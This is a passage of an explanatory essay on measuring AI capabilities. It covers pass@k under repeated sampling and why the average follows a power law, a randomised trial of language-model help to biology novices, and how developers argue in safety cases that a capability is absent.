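| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 | Almost 100% |

More attempts helped all three models, but far less than you would expect from their average scores. If DeepSeek's model had a 15.9% chance of success on each attempt at every software repair, it would have solved 58% of them within five attempts. It actually solved about 30%, and needed 250 attempts to reach 56%. Many of the remaining tasks must have been much harder than average for the model.

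Repeated attempts were still sometimes cheaper. Five attempts at every repair with DeepSeek cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved slightly fewer.

To estimate pass@k, Brown and colleagues avoid simply putting the observed success rate into the formula, which would give answers that are too low on average. If N attempts at a task include C successes, they calculate the chance that k attempts chosen at random from those N include at least one success:

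pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k)

With one success in ten attempts, half of the possible groups of five include the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler formula, with a success rate of 10%, gives 41%.

The gains are also useless if nobody can identify the correct answer. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct final answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are trained to rate answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the accuracy of the selected answers was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Unit tests solve much of this problem for programming, as Lean does for formal proofs.

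Some of the 98.44% may also be lucky guesses, because the test on MATH checks only the final answer. If an answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a program that guesses at random will almost certainly produce it within 10,000 attempts, so a high pass@k on such a test is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than a single proof.

### Why the average falls as a power law

Brown and colleagues noticed that the negative logarithm of the average pass@k often falls roughly as a power of k, the number of attempts. Once most tasks are solved, this quantity is almost equal to the share still unsolved. For example, if 5% remain unsolved, it is −log(0.95), or about 0.051.

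This was puzzling, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. At a success rate of 50%, each extra attempt halves that chance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined results from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average over the problems followed a power law.

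They explain the difference by how success rates vary between tasks. If f(p) is the density of tasks with success rate p, then the average chance of failing all k attempts is:

average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, from p = 0 to 1

After many attempts, only tasks with a small p still contribute much to this integral. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose that near zero the density has the form C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. A smaller b means that more of the tasks near zero lie extremely close to it. Then:

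average failure ≈ C ∫ e^(−pk) p^(b−1) dp

Substituting u = pk takes every k outside the integral:

average failure ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The remaining integral, the gamma function Γ(b), doesn't depend on k. The average therefore falls as k^(−b), although every term in it falls exponentially.

The tasks still unsolved after k attempts explain this result. A task with a success rate well above 1/k has almost certainly been solved by then, so most of the unsolved tasks have success rates around 1/k or lower. After 1,000 attempts, that means about 1 in 1,000 or lower. Further progress depends on how many such tasks there are and how far below 1 in 1,000 their success rates are.

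The table compares four models that each average 50% on one attempt. It gives the share of tasks that each can be expected to leave unsolved.

| Success rates across tasks | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 0.1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% (b = 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Crowded near 0 and near 100% (b = 1/2) | 17.6% | 5.6% | 0.56% |
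| 100% on half the tasks and 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes about ten times as many attempts when b is 1, and about a hundred times as many when b is 1/2. Someone who knows only that a model averages 50% can't tell which row applies, so they can't tell whether to pay for more attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the average falls as a power law for large k, the density of success rates must have the power form near zero. If every task had a success rate of at least 5%, the unsolved share could not exceed 0.95^k, which is 0.6% after 100 attempts. A power law therefore requires enough tasks with success rates close to zero.

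Swapping success and failure in the derivation shows that how slowly pass^k falls as k increases depends on how many tasks have failure rates near zero. The gains from retrying and the losses from requiring success every time therefore depend on opposite ends of the distribution of success rates, and the average does not describe either end.

For a fixed set of tasks, the power law can't continue indefinitely. A set of 128 problems has a hardest problem, and if the model can solve it at all, the average failure rate will fall exponentially once only the hardest few remain unsolved. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average failure rate levels off at their share of the set.

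A very low success rate and a success rate of zero can look identical in a test. Every Pythia model failed all the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. By the rule of three, each problem's success rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but it could be 1 in 100,000 or exactly zero. A million attempts would almost certainly produce a solution if the rate were 1 in 100,000, but no number of attempts would if it were zero.

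Some success rates are too small to measure, so Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the whole distribution, including the number of problems with no successes. In simulations with a known exponent b, the relative error in estimating b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the averages. With all the real MATH data, the two methods gave similar exponents. Both methods still assume a shape for success rates that nobody has measured, as climate scientists did when they estimated temperature limits from the years before 2021. A developer can test that assumption by making more attempts at the tasks with no successes.

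## A biology trial with no average benefit and what it rules out

A developer can give a language model thousands of attempts at one problem, but measuring how much models help people takes volunteers, and a single attempt can last weeks. How much they help is a pressing question in biology, where researchers and governments worry that models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory. On the main outcome, people with language models did no better than those without, but the lack of an average benefit doesn't show that models help no one with such work.

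### Nine successes among 153 novices

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, using harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together simulate producing a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

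The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small counts, are 2.0% to 12.6% and 2.8% to 14.5%. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79. A common approximation for its uncertainty uses the standard error of its logarithm:

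√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small counts and get 0.24 to 2.62. Nearly all of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so the precision depends much more on the nine successes than on the 153 participants.

The data therefore exclude an average benefit of more than about 7 percentage points, or more than 2.6-fold. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected language models to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. The results exclude a rise of 21.6 percentage points but not a doubling, which would add only 6.6 points because so few people succeeded with the internet alone.

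The counts are also weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate, favouring no effect by only about 2.4 to 1. If models made no difference, each of the nine successes would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and exactly four would fall in the language-model group 25% of the time. If models doubled the success rate, this would happen 10% of the time.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned in advance.

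| Comparison | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A further task of the same kind, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture alone, from the counts | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |

The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. In the third row it applies to one task, and the effect on a whole project could be larger. If a model raised the success rate 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three 2.9-fold. The estimate for a further task also assumes that the task resembles the five in the trial, and five tasks provide little information about how much tasks can differ.

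Other results suggest some benefit. People with language models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the stage with language models than without. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones. Still, a small average benefit fits the evidence better than no benefit.

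### Four conclusions that go too far

Some individuals may have gained a lot even though the average effect was near zero. Each participant worked under only one condition, so nobody knows how the four successful users of language models would have done without them. If all four would have failed, then models turned failure into success for 5.2% of people and success into failure for about 6.6%, perhaps by misleading them. Alternatively, models may have hindered 1.4% of people and changed nothing for the rest. Both accounts match the observed rates. The first is far-fetched in full, but a milder version, in which models helped some people and hindered slightly more, is plausible because the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks.

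The trial limits how common such gains can be. Anyone who succeeds only with a model is among those who succeed with one, so their share is below the 12.6% upper limit on that success rate. A few novices could still gain this much. If 1 in 100 did, a group of 77 would include none of them 46% of the time.

To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 people would have to attempt the task with a language model and all fail. That can't happen on tasks that several percent of novices complete without a model. Natural illness causes a similar problem in vaccine trials. Researchers would need a task that novices never complete with the internet alone. They could also have each person attempt similar tasks with and without a model, in random order, but people would use what they learned in the first attempt on the second.

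The results also don't rule out a benefit for skilled users, because the trial excluded them. Even among novices, it provided little evidence about how experience affects the benefit. On the cell culture task, where enough people succeeded for a comparison, the data are consistent with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the benefit to a one-third increase, measured in odds, for each standard deviation of extra experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use models better because they recognise wrong answers and ask more precise questions. Testing this would take a separate trial with experienced researchers and harder tasks. That trial should also measure time saved, because experts may succeed with or without a model.

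Developers already treat the two groups of users separately. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, but was less certain how much it might speed up experts.

Better elicitation, meaning more effort to bring out what a model can do, might also have changed the result. Participants had four hours of training with language models before the trial, and 40% of those in the language-model group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak because the interval for the change in the odds of success runs from a fall of 29% to a rise of 173% for each standard deviation of extra use. Participants also chose how much to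 use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. A better test would randomly assign some people to weeks of training, specialised tools or help from an expert in prompting.

The trial also can't show that later models give no benefit. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got GPT-5 only in August, towards the end. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the trial finished, and they warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. A claim about a new model needs a new trial, or a faster test that has predicted the results of several such trials.

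### What a single success can prove

These gaps reflect the same asymmetry as with METR's long tasks. One verified success shows that a model can do a task, but failures show only that it did not succeed with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

The asymmetry doesn't apply to claims that a model helps people. Five participants succeeded with the internet alone, so a success with a language model doesn't show that the model caused it. Showing that a model helps requires comparing results with and without it, and that comparison is subject to sampling error, as in any other trial.

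A result in statistics is similarly one-sided. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, studied features of a distribution such as its number of modes, or peaks. Data can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but they can't show that it has at most three without further assumptions.

The method starts by collecting every distribution close enough to the data. For 200 results, these can be those whose cumulative curve (the share of results below each value) stays within 9.6 percentage points of the sample's. This collection contains the true distribution with at least 95% probability. If every distribution in the collection has at least three peaks, the true one does too, with the same confidence.

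There is no upper limit on the number of peaks, because distributions in the collection can have arbitrarily many. If a distribution is well inside the collection, adding a thousand tiny peaks that together hold 1% of the results moves its cumulative curve by at most one percentage point, so the new distribution is still in the collection. Small enough changes can't remove existing peaks, however.

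The best a model can do is much like the number of peaks, in that tests can raise the known minimum but can't set a maximum. An untried prompt may reveal an ability without changing any earlier result. However, Donoho assumed random draws from one distribution, whereas testers choose their prompts and have no list of all possible prompts to draw from. The rule of three doesn't apply to prompts that testers would never have tried, so excluding a capability is harder than excluding a frequent event in random sampling. Showing a capability is easier, because a verified success needs no confidence level.

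Extra assumptions can restore an upper limit. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites Donoho as showing that useful confidence bands around an arbitrary curve usually don't exist, and then restricts the curve, for example by requiring it to be smooth. Developers who want to show that a model lacks a capability must also add assumptions, and the strength of their argument depends on how well those assumptions are supported.

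### How developers argue that a capability is absent

Developers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out its usual steps. A red team, a group that acts as an attacker, lists plans a model could follow to cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. If the model fails these tasks even after training on them, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the plans. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies a similar structure to cyberattacks and links each claim to its evidence.

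A proxy task should be easier than the real one, so that failing it implies failing the real one. The biology trial meets this condition only in part. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could do the tasks separately. But they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. Someone with more time and a knowledgeable friend might do better than 5.2%, even on a harder project.

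Developers also need a margin for elicitation methods they haven't tried. In an invented example, a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds on 50% of proxy tasks, and the model scores 5% in the developer's own tests. If later prompts and tools have never more than tripled an earlier model's score, the developer can allow for 15%, which is well below 50%. If the model had scored 20%, the same margin would give 60%, and the developer could no longer argue that the model is below the threshold. The threefold margin is an assumption about untried methods, so the developer should check it against many past models, including those whose scores rose most after release.

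The red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who will use the model. *Safety Cases* also requires the model to remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, so a new tool or further training can invalidate the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety arguments will rely on inability. But if capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers must then argue that people or models won't use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

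Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Treating the model as having reached CB-1 is a precaution that doesn't require proof, but judging that it hasn't reached CB-2 means claiming that it lacks a capability, which requires the assumptions above.

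Anthropic sometimes supports such claims by comparing a model with an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test, so Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not reach the company's threshold for automating AI research. This saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to the assessment of Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 places Mythos 5 below CB-2, but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the same judgement for Mythos 5.1 and noted how heavily it depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that its reviewers knew of dated from 28 May, about three months before Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1. If a new model fails an old test, the result can still support an argument that the model lacks the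 capability, but if it passes, the developer needs a harder test.

### From "cannot rule out" to a demonstrated capability

In OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, an inability argument failed before anyone had demonstrated the capability. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

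That statement meant that Astra's early results were too strong for OpenAI to argue that it wasn't Critical, which is a weaker claim than saying that it was. OpenAI still paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security rules. This was sensible, because waiting for a demonstration would have left the model under weaker controls if it was already dangerous.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical based on new evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Astra can't have memorised flaws that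 nobody had published, so these successes are much stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

OpenAI's published examples still don't settle every part of the definition. Success against one browser and one operating system proves that Astra can break into some protected systems, but not that it would succeed often enough to meet the definition's "many". OpenAI had to judge that itself. After the designation, OpenAI based its case for release on safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its actions, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* had predicted.

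### Whether anyone can ever rule a capability out

If better testers might always have succeeded where others failed, it can seem that no amount of testing could ever clear a model. A developer might reasonably object that this standard makes testing pointless, since only unfavorable results would count.

A developer can rule out a capability relative to a stated effort and limit. The biology trial supports the claim that, with mid-2025 models, four hours of training and eight weeks in the laboratory, novices like the participants complete the core tasks at a rate below 12.6%. This claim does not cover experts with six months, but it is specific and useful, and a later trial could show it to be wrong.

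Stronger claims of this kind quickly become expensive to support. Suppose ten expert teams each spend six months with a model and all fail. If the teams were a random sample of the attackers that worry the developer, up to 26% of such attackers could still succeed, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 teams. No developer is likely to pay for this, so the case for a low limit has to rely mostly on easier proxy tasks and a margin for elicitation. It also has to compare the testers' effort with what real attackers could put in, which may be hard to know.

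A stated limit is also of little use if the developer can move it. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that the change weakens the policy.

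The objection has merit. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic accepts that the model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet places it below CB-2. Under the older wording, that might have been enough to put Mythos 5 over the threshold. Readers comparing "not CB-2" judgements across Anthropic's cards therefore need to know which version of the threshold each one used.
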